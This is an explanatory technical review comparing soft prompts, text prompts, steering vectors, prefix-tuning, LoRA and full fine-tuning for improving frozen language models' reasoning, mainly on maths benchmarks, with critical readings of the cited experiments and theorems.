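# Soft prompts, text prompts and fine-tuning: how far a frozen language model's reasoning can be improved

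## What each method changes, and how the results are compared

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set by training. To get better answers on a kind of task, such as mathematics, developers can train the model further and let its weights change, which is called fine-tuning. They can also freeze the model, keeping all its weights fixed, and instead look for a better instruction in words, feed in a few extra vectors that correspond to no word, or add a learned vector inside the network.

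Frozen models sometimes gain nearly as much as fine-tuned ones, which saves money and may help show what training does. If a soft prompt of twenty well-chosen vectors can take a model most of the way to its fine-tuned score, fine-tuning may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had, and if it can't, fine-tuning may have created a new one. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and much of it comes from base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

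### From text to hidden state

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table assigns each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers, called an embedding. The running example here is a model with 36 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, which means each embedding has 4,096 numbers. Each layer takes in one vector of 4,096 numbers per token and outputs an altered one. A token's vector at any layer is called its hidden state.

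Information passes between tokens through attention, which *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) describes as a weighted average. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from every hidden state. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Early tokens can therefore influence everything after them, which is why prompts work.

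### Where each method acts

A text prompt, also called a hard or discrete prompt, is an instruction in ordinary tokens, with no numbers to train. A person or a search program picks the words. The search is awkward because swapping one word for another is a discrete change, so there is no gradient to follow towards a better choice.

Soft prompts can be adjusted gradually, without the jumps between words that come with editing a text prompt. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few extra vectors in front of the input embeddings and let training give them any values, whether or not they match a word. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, use 32 such vectors and start them from the embeddings of a written strategy, such as splitting a problem into cases. Since the embeddings of any text prompt are themselves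 a possible soft prompt, the best soft prompt of a given length can't do worse than the best text prompt of that length on the problems used for the search. Training may not find that best soft prompt, however. Xu and colleagues call their vectors prefixes, but their method is different from prefix-tuning.

Prefix-tuning puts learned vectors before the content at every attention layer. In Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), each prefix position has its own key and value at each layer, which the tokens that follow can attend to. They consider this more expressive than learned input vectors, which they in turn consider more expressive than any text prompt. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix with a large helper network, which they discarded after training. Even so, theoretical work summarised by Xu and colleagues suggests that prompts and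 prefixes often elicit what the network can already compute, without changing its internal computation.

A steering vector changes the hidden state directly instead of acting through attention. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) adds one learned vector at the end of each layer, and that vector is the same for every token.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, learns a change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix in the running example has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million, while the two thin matrices at rank 4 together have 32,768. Because the change multiplies the matrix's input, the resulting shift varies from token to token, unlike a steering vector's. After training, developers can add the product to the original matrix, so LoRA counts as fine-tuning even though it trains few parameters.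 Lialin and colleagues put the share of parameters trained at 0.01% to 0.5% and the share changed at around 30%, whereas full fine-tuning may change all of them.

| Method | What training or search sets | Trained values in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | the choice of tokens | none |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | extra input embeddings | 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 |
| Steering vectors, one per layer | additions to the hidden state | 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 |
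| LoRA, rank 4, one square matrix per layer | a low-rank change to weights | 36 × 2 × 4 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 |
| Prefix-tuning, 20 positions | a key and a value at every layer | 20 × 36 × 2 × 4,096 = 5,898,240 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | billions |

The counts in the LoRA and prefix-tuning rows depend on choices such as the rank and the width of the keys, so they are meant to show only the order of magnitude. In a real case, Lester and colleagues count 20,480 values in a five-vector soft prompt for a model with 11 billion weights. Training a soft prompt at the input still requires sending the error signal back through the whole frozen network, so the saving is mostly in memory.

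### Two ways to train

All the trainable methods in the table can learn from worked solutions. The trainer supplies a problem with its full solution and adjusts the trainable numbers so that the model gives each next token of the solution a higher probability. The solutions come from people or from a stronger model.

The alternative is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The trainer needs only the correct final answer, and the model writes its own solutions. One complete sampled solution is a rollout. Many of the experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. With simple right-or-wrong marking, it goes like this:

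1. The current model writes a group of rollouts for one problem, say eight. (*DeepSeekMath* used 64.)
2. A checking program marks each rollout 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two right out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the deviation 0.43, so each right rollout scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
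4. The update makes every token of a positive-scoring rollout more likely and every token of a negative-scoring one less likely, in proportion to the score.
5. A cap removes the incentive to push any token's probability far from its old value in one go. The original version also penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

The experimenter chooses whether step 4 updates all the weights, a soft prompt or a set of steering vectors. Sinii and colleagues use a simpler variant of GRPO that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

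If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every mark equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The update can also reinforce only text that the model itself has produced. Training therefore gains nothing from a problem the model never solves, although a worked solution from outside could still help.

### Benchmarks and scores

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. MATH is a larger set of competition problems, and MATH-500 is a 500-problem test drawn from it. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is much harder and has only 30 problems a year. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on one year's exam, so small differences in score mean little. For a score of 10% on 30 problems, Xu and colleagues report a standard error of 5.6 points.

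Sampling involves chance, so researchers give the model several attempts per problem. Avg@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems and the model makes four attempts at each. If it always solves one and never the other, Avg@4 and Pass@4 are both 50%. If it solves each problem in two attempts out of four, Avg@4 is still 50% but Pass@4 is 100%.

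Avg@k estimates how often a single answer will be right, whatever k is. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, so it rises with k and is closer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all. A model with a 5% chance per attempt solves a problem about 99.9% of the time in 128 independent attempts. Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k, because checking only the final answer doesn't reveal whether the reasoning was sound. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read solutions by hand to check for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that their base model solved at all, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning, which suggests that guessing was a minor problem there.

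### The share of the gain recovered

To compare a frozen method with fine-tuning, one can ask how much of the improvement it captures:

share of the gain recovered = (method's score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula under the name recovery rate. For example, if a base model scored 20%, a soft prompt raised the score to 60%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 70%, the soft prompt would have recovered 40 of the 50 points gained by fine-tuning, or 80%. A rate above 100% means the method beat fine-tuning.

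The base score is subtracted in both the numerator and the denominator, so the result depends heavily on it. In the invented example, suppose a clearer instruction alone would have raised the base model's score to 50%. The soft prompt still reaches 60% and the fine-tuned model 70%, but the share is now 10 points out of 20, or 50%.

Checkers require the answer in a set form, usually inside a LaTeX box. A base model that solves a problem but writes the result in a plain sentence, or keeps generating until it hits the length limit, gets zero for it. Two of the base models tested by Sinii and colleagues start between 0.6% and 1.5% on GSM8K and MATH, and these scores probably reflect format as much as arithmetic.

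The same model can have very different starting scores in different papers. Xu and colleagues report 30.0% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues report 71.1% for it, using a different prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Full fine-tuning raises the model's score to 59.8% in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which is still below Zhang and colleagues' score for the unmodified model. Shares from different papers are therefore comparable only if the starting scores are comparable.

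The share is also unstable when the gain is small. On 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They then let the frozen base model write the answers but swapped in the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

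### Brought out or created?

The view that training brings out ability the base model already has rests partly on Pass@k. *DeepSeekMath* noted that reinforcement learning made majority votes over several answers more accurate without raising Pass@k. Yue and colleagues tested up to 1,024 attempts per problem and found that base models catch up with their trained versions and then overtake them as the number of attempts grows. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained counterpart by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a smaller test, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the untrained version solved all of them within 64 attempts.

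Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, forced Olmo-3-7B, a frozen base model, to open every answer with just two tokens, a full stop with line breaks and then "Okay". Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. The opening contains no mathematics, and they argue that it works because "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of the model's training data. To test this, they repeated that stage of training with "okay" replaced by "chicken" in the data. When forced to open every answer with "Chicken", the model trained on the edited data scored 37.2% on MATH-500, and a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4%.

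A fixed opening word helps less on harder problems. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues found that it recovered 35% of the gain, and most of the rest came from choices later in the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning perfects sub-tasks that the model can already do and chains them into solutions that the base model did not have. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 released models for new abilities of this kind and found little sign of them. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 points to the score, and the gains came mostly from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often. But all 20 started from models already trained to reason at length, so the result is weaker evidence about base models.

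Part of the disagreement is over what "already had" means. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so the claim is meaningful only when the number is practical. A learned vector could also recover a high share partly because training added information about the task. The 81,920 numbers of a 20-vector soft prompt take up about 164 kilobytes at 16 bits each, as much as a short book, and training could in principle store hints in them, though the frozen weights would have to make use of those hints. A two-token opening is still better evidence of an ability the model already had than a large prefix trained on thousands of similar problems, even where both reach the same score.

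## Soft prompts trained on example answers: from language understanding to multi-step maths

The case for soft prompts rests largely on one experiment from 2021. Lester and colleagues at Google adapted each of the T5 language models, which have between 77 million and 11 billion weights, to the same tasks both by training a soft prompt in front of the frozen model and by fine-tuning all the weights. Fine-tuning did better at the smaller sizes, but its lead shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights. Since then researchers have often treated it as a rule that soft prompts catch up once a model is big enough, and *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) still repeats this, citing the same experiment. But the tasks in that experiment had answers of a word or two, while a maths problem can need many lines of working.

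### The gap that closed

Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-understanding tasks. In one task the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it, and in another it judges whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a separate soft prompt of 100 vectors for each task, for 30,000 steps, on questions with known answers. For the largest model, that is 409,600 trained numbers per task, compared with 11 billion for fine-tuning.

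T5 had learned by filling gaps in sentences, with special markers in place of the missing words, so it had never read or written normal text. They therefore trained every size for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text before freezing the weights. Without this step, only two of the five sizes worked well, including the largest. The middle sizes failed on many tasks to learn to give a permitted answer, and instead copied parts of the question or wrote nothing.

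The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each task and also a single model on all the tasks together, which gave stronger results. At 11 billion weights, soft prompts matched the single model, averaging 90.5 across the benchmark. These scores are probably a little high because they come from the development set, which the researchers also used to decide when to stop training. But they put similar effort into tuning the settings for both methods, with 40 trial runs for soft prompts and 37 for fine-tuning, so there's no obvious bias towards either.

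The comparison with text prompts is weaker because it involves two different models. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with a text prompt containing a few solved examples, while a fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion weights had reached 89.3. With a soft prompt, T5-Large scored higher than GPT-3 despite having under 800 million weights. When Lester and colleagues gave GPT-3's text prompts to their own T5 models, the scores fell far below those of GPT-3 models of similar size. They attributed this to T5's different training data and design and its shorter inputs. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the soft prompt's gain a good text prompt could have achieved on the same frozen model.

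Most model sizes needed around 20 vectors to do well, and the small models did much worse when the vectors started from random values than from the embeddings of real words. At 11 billion weights, the starting point stopped mattering. Even a single vector gave strong results at that size, which is decent evidence that the largest T5 could already do the tasks. In one case, soft prompts also held up better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the soft-prompted model scored 66.8 on questions about school textbooks and the fine-tuned one scored 54.3, although they finished within two points of each other on five other question sets.

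### What was left at smaller sizes

At about the same time, Li and Liang tested input-layer vectors on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights. The task was to turn a short table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence or two, about 23 words on average. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference texts. Full fine-tuning scored 68.2, and prefix-tuning, which trains vectors at every layer, scored 69.7. Training vectors at the input layer alone scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty.

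Since doubling the number of vectors didn't help, the shortfall seems to come from where the vectors act. Another variant supports this. Li and Liang moved the every-layer vectors from the front to between the table and the sentence, where they can affect how the model writes the sentence but not how it reads the table. With a single position there, the model still scored 67.9, well above any result at the input layer. They also tested news summarisation with BART, another model of that period, and even prefix-tuning scored 1.2 to 2.2 points below fine-tuning on a word-overlap measure. They suggested that the longer inputs and the need to pick out the key content might explain the gap.

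In *Residual Prompt Tuning*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) tried to close the gap with fine-tuning at small model sizes by making soft prompts easier to train. They passed each vector through a small two-layer network and added the output to the original vector. After training, they kept the resulting vectors and discarded the network. With 100 vectors, T5-Base (about 250 million weights) scored 63.1 on SuperGLUE with ordinary soft prompts and 70.5 with the new method, against 76.2 with fine-tuning. T5-Large scored 74.5 with either kind of soft prompt, against 82.3 with fine-tuning. The new method therefore closed over half of the gap for the smaller model but did not reduce the gap of about eight points for the larger one.

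Most of that gap comes from a few tasks. The table compares their results for T5-Large, using ten-vector soft prompts, with Lester and colleagues' results for the 11-billion-weight model, using 100-vector soft prompts.

| Task | T5-Large, soft prompt | T5-Large, fine-tuned | 11 billion weights, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a yes-or-no question on a passage (BoolQ) | 83.4 | 85.4 | 91.1 |
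| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 86.4 | 87.8 | 92.6 |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (WiC) | 67.5 | 69.3 | 76.2 |
| Pick the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 54.0 | 83.4 | 98.8 |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 31.0 | 86.3 | 95.8 |

With a model of under 800 million weights, the soft prompt is already within two points of fine-tuning on the first three tasks, but it barely beats guessing on COPA, which offers two options. COPA, WSC and ReCoRD (a task about filling in a missing name) account for about 90% of the gap at this prompt length. The 11-billion-weight model does well on all of them, so the gap closes mainly through large jumps on a few tasks, from very poor scores to nearly perfect ones.

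The two papers used different versions of T5, so the last column is only a rough guide. The fine-tuned scores also call for caution, because Razdaibiedina and colleagues took them from the original T5 paper rather than rerunning them. According to Lester and colleagues, T5's published SuperGLUE entry benefited from extra supervised training, and extra pronoun data in particular helps on WSC. This may explain part of the eight-point gap.

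### From one word to many lines

Researchers have tested methods like these mainly on short-answer tasks. *PEFT-Bench* (2025), which proposes a broader benchmark for methods that train few parameters, lists this among the field's problems and mentions SuperGLUE and its predecessor GLUE in particular.

Even where soft prompts have caught up with fine-tuning on short answers, the gap could reopen on long ones because errors compound across steps. Suppose a soft prompt gets each step right 97% of the time and fine-tuning 98%. The difference would be hard to notice on a one-step task, but on a problem that needs ten correct steps, the soft prompt would succeed 74% of the time and fine-tuning 82%, if mistakes are independent. The training examples also differ. A SuperGLUE example trains the vectors on one or two output tokens, while a worked maths solution trains them on every token in it, including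 many that are just phrasing.

The vectors also stay in place for the whole answer, so a prompt that helps the model start a solution is still there two hundred tokens later, when the model should be attending to the steps it has already written.

### Dynamic Prompt Corruption

Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*. They trained ordinary soft prompts of 100 vectors on worked maths solutions for three open models, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested them on GSM8K, MATH and AQuA, which has algebra questions with five answer options each. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same problem and prompt always produced the same answer. The last column shows the accuracy of their repair method, Dynamic Prompt Corruption (DPC).

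| Model | Test | Frozen model alone | Ordinary soft prompt | Soft prompt with DPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | GSM8K | 29.5 | 38.1 | 41.9 |
| | MATH | 2.0 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| | AQuA | 21.0 | 22.4 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 64.9 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| | MATH | 30.0 | 33.7 | 36.3 |
| | AQuA | 34.0 | 38.5 | 42.5 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 37.9 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
| | MATH | 5.1 | 15.0 | 16.4 |
| | AQuA | 26.0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |

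They warn in their abstract that soft prompts bring limited improvement on complex reasoning and may even make a model worse. The ordinary soft prompt still beat the frozen model in all nine comparisons, by between 0.6 and 11.6 points, but it did harm on individual problems. For example, the model answers one GSM8K question correctly on its own and incorrectly with the soft prompt. In total, the soft prompt corrected more answers than it made wrong, but for Llama-3 on GSM8K the net gain was only 0.6 points.

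I would not read much into the larger gains either, and the reason is in the appendix.

Fan and colleagues started the soft prompts for Llama-2 and Mistral from the embeddings of one solved problem in the training set, including its full solution and its answer in the required form. These models therefore began training with something close to a text prompt containing a worked example, while Llama-3's soft prompt started from random numbers. On GSM8K, Llama-2 gained 8.6 points, Mistral 11.6 and Llama-3 only 0.6. Fan and colleagues don't report scores with the same solved problem given as plain text, so a good deal of Llama-2's and Mistral's gains could come from the example. Answer format may also explain some of Llama-2's low starting score on MATH.

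#### When the vectors help and when they hurt

To see what the vectors were doing, they measured how strongly each position in the text influences another. For each layer they computed a saliency score:

S(i, j) = | sum over attention heads of A(i, j) × ∂L/∂A(i, j) |

Here A(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, and the second factor is how much the model's loss would change if that attention changed. A link scores high only if the model uses it and the output depends on it.

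The soft prompt's influence on the question and the solution peaked between layers 2 and 10, near the input. In some problems, one of the soft prompt's hundred vectors dominated, with more than ten times the average influence. In a sample of 100 problems, this dominance in the early layers tended to occur when the later part of the solution still drew heavily on the soft prompt in the last layer. The later steps of 50 right answers relied less on the soft prompt, and more on the question and the earlier steps, than those of 50 wrong answers.

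Their explanation is that soft prompts work like background knowledge, which helps the model understand the question and start answering but distracts it after that. This is plausible, but a correlation over 100 answers doesn't establish it. The causation could also run the other way, if a model that is already failing at a hard problem relies more on the prompt because its own working is no help.

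#### Detecting and masking

DPC leaves the trained soft prompt as it is and adjusts it problem by problem:

1. The model writes a complete solution with the ordinary soft prompt.
2. For every token in the second half of the solution, the method measures the influence of the soft prompt in the last layer. A token counts as affected if this exceeds the average influence on the first half.
3. If the share of affected tokens passes a cut-off, the method treats the solution as probably wrong. In a solution of 120 tokens with 40 affected tokens among the last 60, the share would be 67%.
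4. For those problems only, it finds the vector with the strongest pile-up in the early layers and masks it. It also zeroes the smallest 10% of the values in the other vectors.
5. The model answers again with the altered prompt.

DPC beat the ordinary soft prompt in all nine comparisons. The abstract reports improvements of 4 to 8 points, but those in the table range from 1.4 to 8.7 and average 3.2, and only two of the nine reach 4. Part of the discrepancy comes from an error in the text, which gives Llama-3's AQuA score before DPC as 33.7, which is its MATH score. The table gives 38.5, so the gain is 4.0 points, not 8.8.

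Fan and colleagues tested two cut-down versions of their method on Llama-3. Masking the dominant vector on every problem, with no detection step, gave 65.8 on GSM8K, almost the same as the ordinary soft prompt's 65.5. Most of the gain therefore depends on picking the right problems. Masking one randomly chosen vector out of a hundred gave 51.3, a loss of 14 points, which suggests that the trained prompt is quite brittle. Neither result shows whether dropping the soft prompt altogether on the flagged problems would have worked just as well.

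The cut-offs are another weakness. The researchers set them after comparing many solutions across datasets and models, so they may be tuned to the test data. The method is also slow, since it needs a full solution before it can decide whether to write another. Some side results look odd. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions that mostly have four options, Llama-3 with an ordinary soft prompt scored 13.2%, about half the score expected from guessing. Such a low score usually means there is a problem with the answer format or the scoring.

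The biggest gap in the experiment is that it has no fine-tuned model, so the share of the gain recovered can't be worked out.

### Mellow: a frozen model near chance

*Mellow* (Deshmukh, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) does include a comparison with fine-tuning, and it's lopsided. The Mellow model answers questions about sound recordings. An audio encoder turns a recording into vectors, and a small network called the mapper converts these into the input format of SmolLM2, a language model with only 135 million weights. SmolLM2 receives the converted vectors ahead of the written question.

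One of the tests gives the model a recording and a sentence, and the model must classify the sentence as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Random guessing gets a third right. The table shows accuracy on two sets of recordings, with the mapper trained in every case.

| Language model | Clotho recordings | AudioCaps recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.4 | 31.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.3 | 84.2 |
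| LoRA, rank 256 | 86.7 | 89.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.0 | 90.9 |

LoRA at rank 8 trains about 460,000 parameters in the language model and closes 78% of the gap to full fine-tuning on the Clotho recordings. On MMAU, a broader test of reasoning about audio, the frozen model scored 28.6, close to the 26.0 for random guessing, while full fine-tuning scored 46.3.

Deshmukh and colleagues call the frozen setup prefix-tuning, but unlike in standard prefix-tuning, the vectors enter only at the input layer. Unlike an ordinary soft prompt, they also change with each recording, because the mapper computes them from the sound. The mapper therefore has to steer the language model and also convey the sound to it, although the model was trained only on text. If the mapper doesn't convey the sound, the model can't reason about the recording, however good its reasoning is. There are signs of this failure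 on AudioCaps, where the task was simply to describe recordings, which takes little reasoning. The frozen version scored 5.3 there against 18.6 for the fine-tuned one, although the scores on Clotho were close, at 8.6 and 9.8.

With GPT-2 frozen, replacing the simple mapper with a larger transformer raised accuracy on the Clotho sentences from 32.1 to 43.9. This was still far below the 93.4 reached by fine-tuning GPT-2 with the simple mapper.

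### Size, task or answer length

Model size is the best explanation for Mellow's result. Its answers are single labels, like those in SuperGLUE, so length can't be the problem. SuperGLUE also includes a similar task in plain text, RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Razdaibiedina and colleagues trained ten-vector soft prompts for it on BERT-Base, an older model with 110 million weights, and got 53.1%, where guessing gets about half right and fine-tuning got 65.1%. Soft prompts got 63.7% on T5-Base and 86.4% on T5-Large, against 74.6% and 87.8% for fine-tuning. A frozen model of Mellow's size does badly at this sort of judgement even without sound. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) assumed this in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, and trained the weights along with the soft prompt when they taught small models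 to reason.

Size doesn't explain the maths results. The three models that Fan and colleagues used have between 7 and 13 billion weights, about where the gap on SuperGLUE disappeared. If only size mattered, soft prompts should do nearly as well as fine-tuning on maths at this size, and the experiment doesn't show otherwise. But the gains in the table don't follow size. Llama-3-8B, the strongest of the three to begin with, gained least on GSM8K and MATH, while the smaller Mistral-7B gained most.

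*Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*

(2026) addresses scale more directly and, contrary to the 2021 result, describes soft prompts as generally less effective on larger models. It gives this as a reason for running its detailed analysis only on Gemma-2B-IT, a small model from Google. It also reports GSM8K scores for five models. An ordinary soft prompt brought DeepSeek-7B-Chat to 48.2% and Qwen1.5-14B to 72.0%. Prefix-tuning did better on all five, by 2.8 to 4.0 points, so the advantage of every-layer vectors that Li and Liang saw on GPT-2 was still there at 14 billion weights. DPC beat the ordinary soft prompt by 4.4 to 5.8 points, a larger and steadier gain than its inventors measured. But the table has no scores for the frozen models alone or after full fine-tuning, so Qwen's 72.0% may be due more to the model than to the soft prompt, and the table can't show whether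 soft prompts help larger models less.

The kind of task probably matters as much as its length. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) suggests that soft prompts can be the better choice when a model already partly understands a task and mainly needs good prompting, while LoRA may do better when the task needs knowledge far from what the model has learned, such as mathematical reasoning. That would fit the jump on COPA and WSC if the 11-billion-weight T5 had picked up the common sense those tasks need and T5-Large had not. How far maths is from what a model has learned depends on the model. Current base models have seen a great deal of mathematics, so by this reasoning soft prompts would be the better choice for them.

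*Soft Thinking*, by Creo, Guéret and colleagues, is an intermediate case, with a large model, short answers and a task that needs recall. For a 2025 competition on completing facts, such as the city where a person died, they kept Qwen3-8B frozen and put ten learned vectors where the model would normally write out its reasoning, with a separate set for each type of fact. The average score (macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1) rose from 0.212 with a plain text prompt to 0.398. Nearly all of the improvement came from facts that a well-read person could guess. The score for cities of death rose from 0.080 to 0.540, and the researchers point out that Dublin is a good guess for someone with an Irish name. The score fell from 0.240 to 0.190 for the areas of countries and islands, and from 0.117 to 0.057 for award winners. They chose fixed vectors because questions about the same type of fact need similar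 reasoning, and they expected maths problems to vary more. If they're right, one soft prompt is unlikely to work well for all of mathematics, and a steering method that adapts to the problem, as DPC crudely does, has an advantage.

An experiment that would settle the matter would use one family of models in several sizes, train soft prompts and fine-tune all the weights on the same worked solutions, and also report the frozen model's score with a decent text prompt. Lester and colleagues did most of this for SuperGLUE. For maths, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA and two much smaller variants of it on GSM8K and MATH, all of which change the weights, but it does not test soft prompts. Xu and colleagues compare soft prompts with full fine-tuning on maths, but they train the prompts mainly by reinforcement learning.

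## What text prompts can make a fixed model do: counting arguments, proofs and a coin-flip experiment

A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the number of text prompts of a given length is too. A frozen model that always picks its most probable next token can therefore be made to behave in at most that many ways. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, used this limit to compare one text token with one soft vector in the simplest case, where the user supplies one token and the model replies with one token.

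With a vocabulary of V tokens, a one-token text prompt can select at most V behaviours, where a behaviour is a rule that gives a one-token reply to every possible user token. Each of the V user tokens can have any of V replies, so there are V to the power V such rules. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a one-token text prompt can select at most 3 of the 27 rules.

A soft vector can take infinitely many values, so counting doesn't limit it in the same way. But a network might not be able to turn those values into different behaviour. Petrov and colleagues proved that at least one can, by building a transformer with a single attention layer in which one soft vector selects any of the V to the power V rules. It works like a lookup table. Suppose the rule is that token 1 gets the reply 3, token 2 gets 1, and token 3 gets 2:

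1. The soft vector has one number for each user token, and that number stores the reply. Reply 1 is stored as 0, reply 2 as 1/3 and reply 3 as 2/3, so this rule becomes (2/3, 0, 1/3).
2. The user types token 3, whose embedding is (0, 0, 1). One attention head copies the soft vector, another copies the user's token, and the layer adds them to get (2/3, 0, 4/3).
3. The next layer subtracts 1 from every number and sets negative results to zero, which leaves (0, 0, 1/3).
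4. The last layers add up the numbers and give the highest score to the token whose code is nearest to 1/3, which is token 2.

The researchers chose every weight of this transformer for the purpose, and they say that trained models don't work like this. The vector also needs one number for each token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens, while an embedding in the running example has 4,096 numbers.

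A longer text prompt can also make up the difference. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 possible three-token prompts, exactly as many as there are rules. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the prompt would have to be 32,000 tokens long to match the number of rules, though hardly any of those rules would be useful.

Petrov and colleagues ran one check on a trained model, Meta's LLaMA-7B. Prompting it with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn produced 24,426 different completions. By varying a single soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, without trying to find them all. So a soft vector can make a real model produce outputs that no single token can, but the count doesn't measure whether any of the extra outputs are better.

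The network needn't be purpose-built if the soft prompt is long enough. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) proved that a network with one attention layer and random, untrained weights can almost always approximate any function in a broad class, roughly those that don't change too abruptly, when given a suitable soft prompt. Each soft vector represents one known point of the target function. Attention then averages the known values, giving more weight to nearby points, which is a statistical method called kernel regression.

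Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt. For a reasonably smooth function of ten variables, halving the error takes about 64 times as many vectors. The theorem concerns numerical functions, not language, but it is an extreme case of a prompt supplying the ability itself, because this network has learned nothing and everything specific to the target comes from the prompt.

### Limits on text prompts

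Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove several limits for text prompts alone. Here, a task is a finite list of questions with one given answer each, and the transformer's weights are fixed and the same prompt goes before every question. They measure success by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly the given answer, averaged over the questions. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a 50% chance and 2.3 to 10%. Most of the theorems limit the prompt to at most c × L^d tokens, where L is the length of the longest answer and c and d are constants. They call such prompts polynomial.

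Their first result is that finding the best polynomial prompt is NP-hard, even for a task with a single question, so no known method can solve every case in polynomial time. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. It converts each 3-SAT problem into a transformer and a task for which a good enough prompt exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. But the result covers the worst case, for transformers constructed in the proof, so it doesn't show that good prompts for an ordinary language model are hard to find. In practice, people search for a prompt that improves on the last one, which may not be the best possible.

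The second result limits what prompts can achieve even with unlimited search time. Yu and colleagues construct questions for which no transformer can produce every possible set of answers at low loss with prompts of polynomial length. The argument compares two questions with different answers. As the prompt gets longer, the question becomes a smaller part of the input, so the model's outputs for the two questions become more alike and it can't do well on both. The limit depends on answers being arbitrarily long. If they have a maximum length, a transformer designed around the questions can give any set of answers with the right prompt.

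#### Too short and too long

They prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer can barely change the average loss per token. A prompt may strongly affect the start of an answer, but its influence fades as the model writes more. They conclude that a short instruction such as "Please solve the problem step by step" won't let a model write a long proof that it couldn't otherwise write.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and a prompt raises the probability of the first token from 1% to 100% and changes nothing else. The loss per token falls by less than 0.005, but the whole answer becomes 100 times more likely. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out large gains from a very short opening, like the one Wang and colleagues got with "Okay". The loss also depends on only one answer per question, whereas a maths problem usually has many correct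 solutions.

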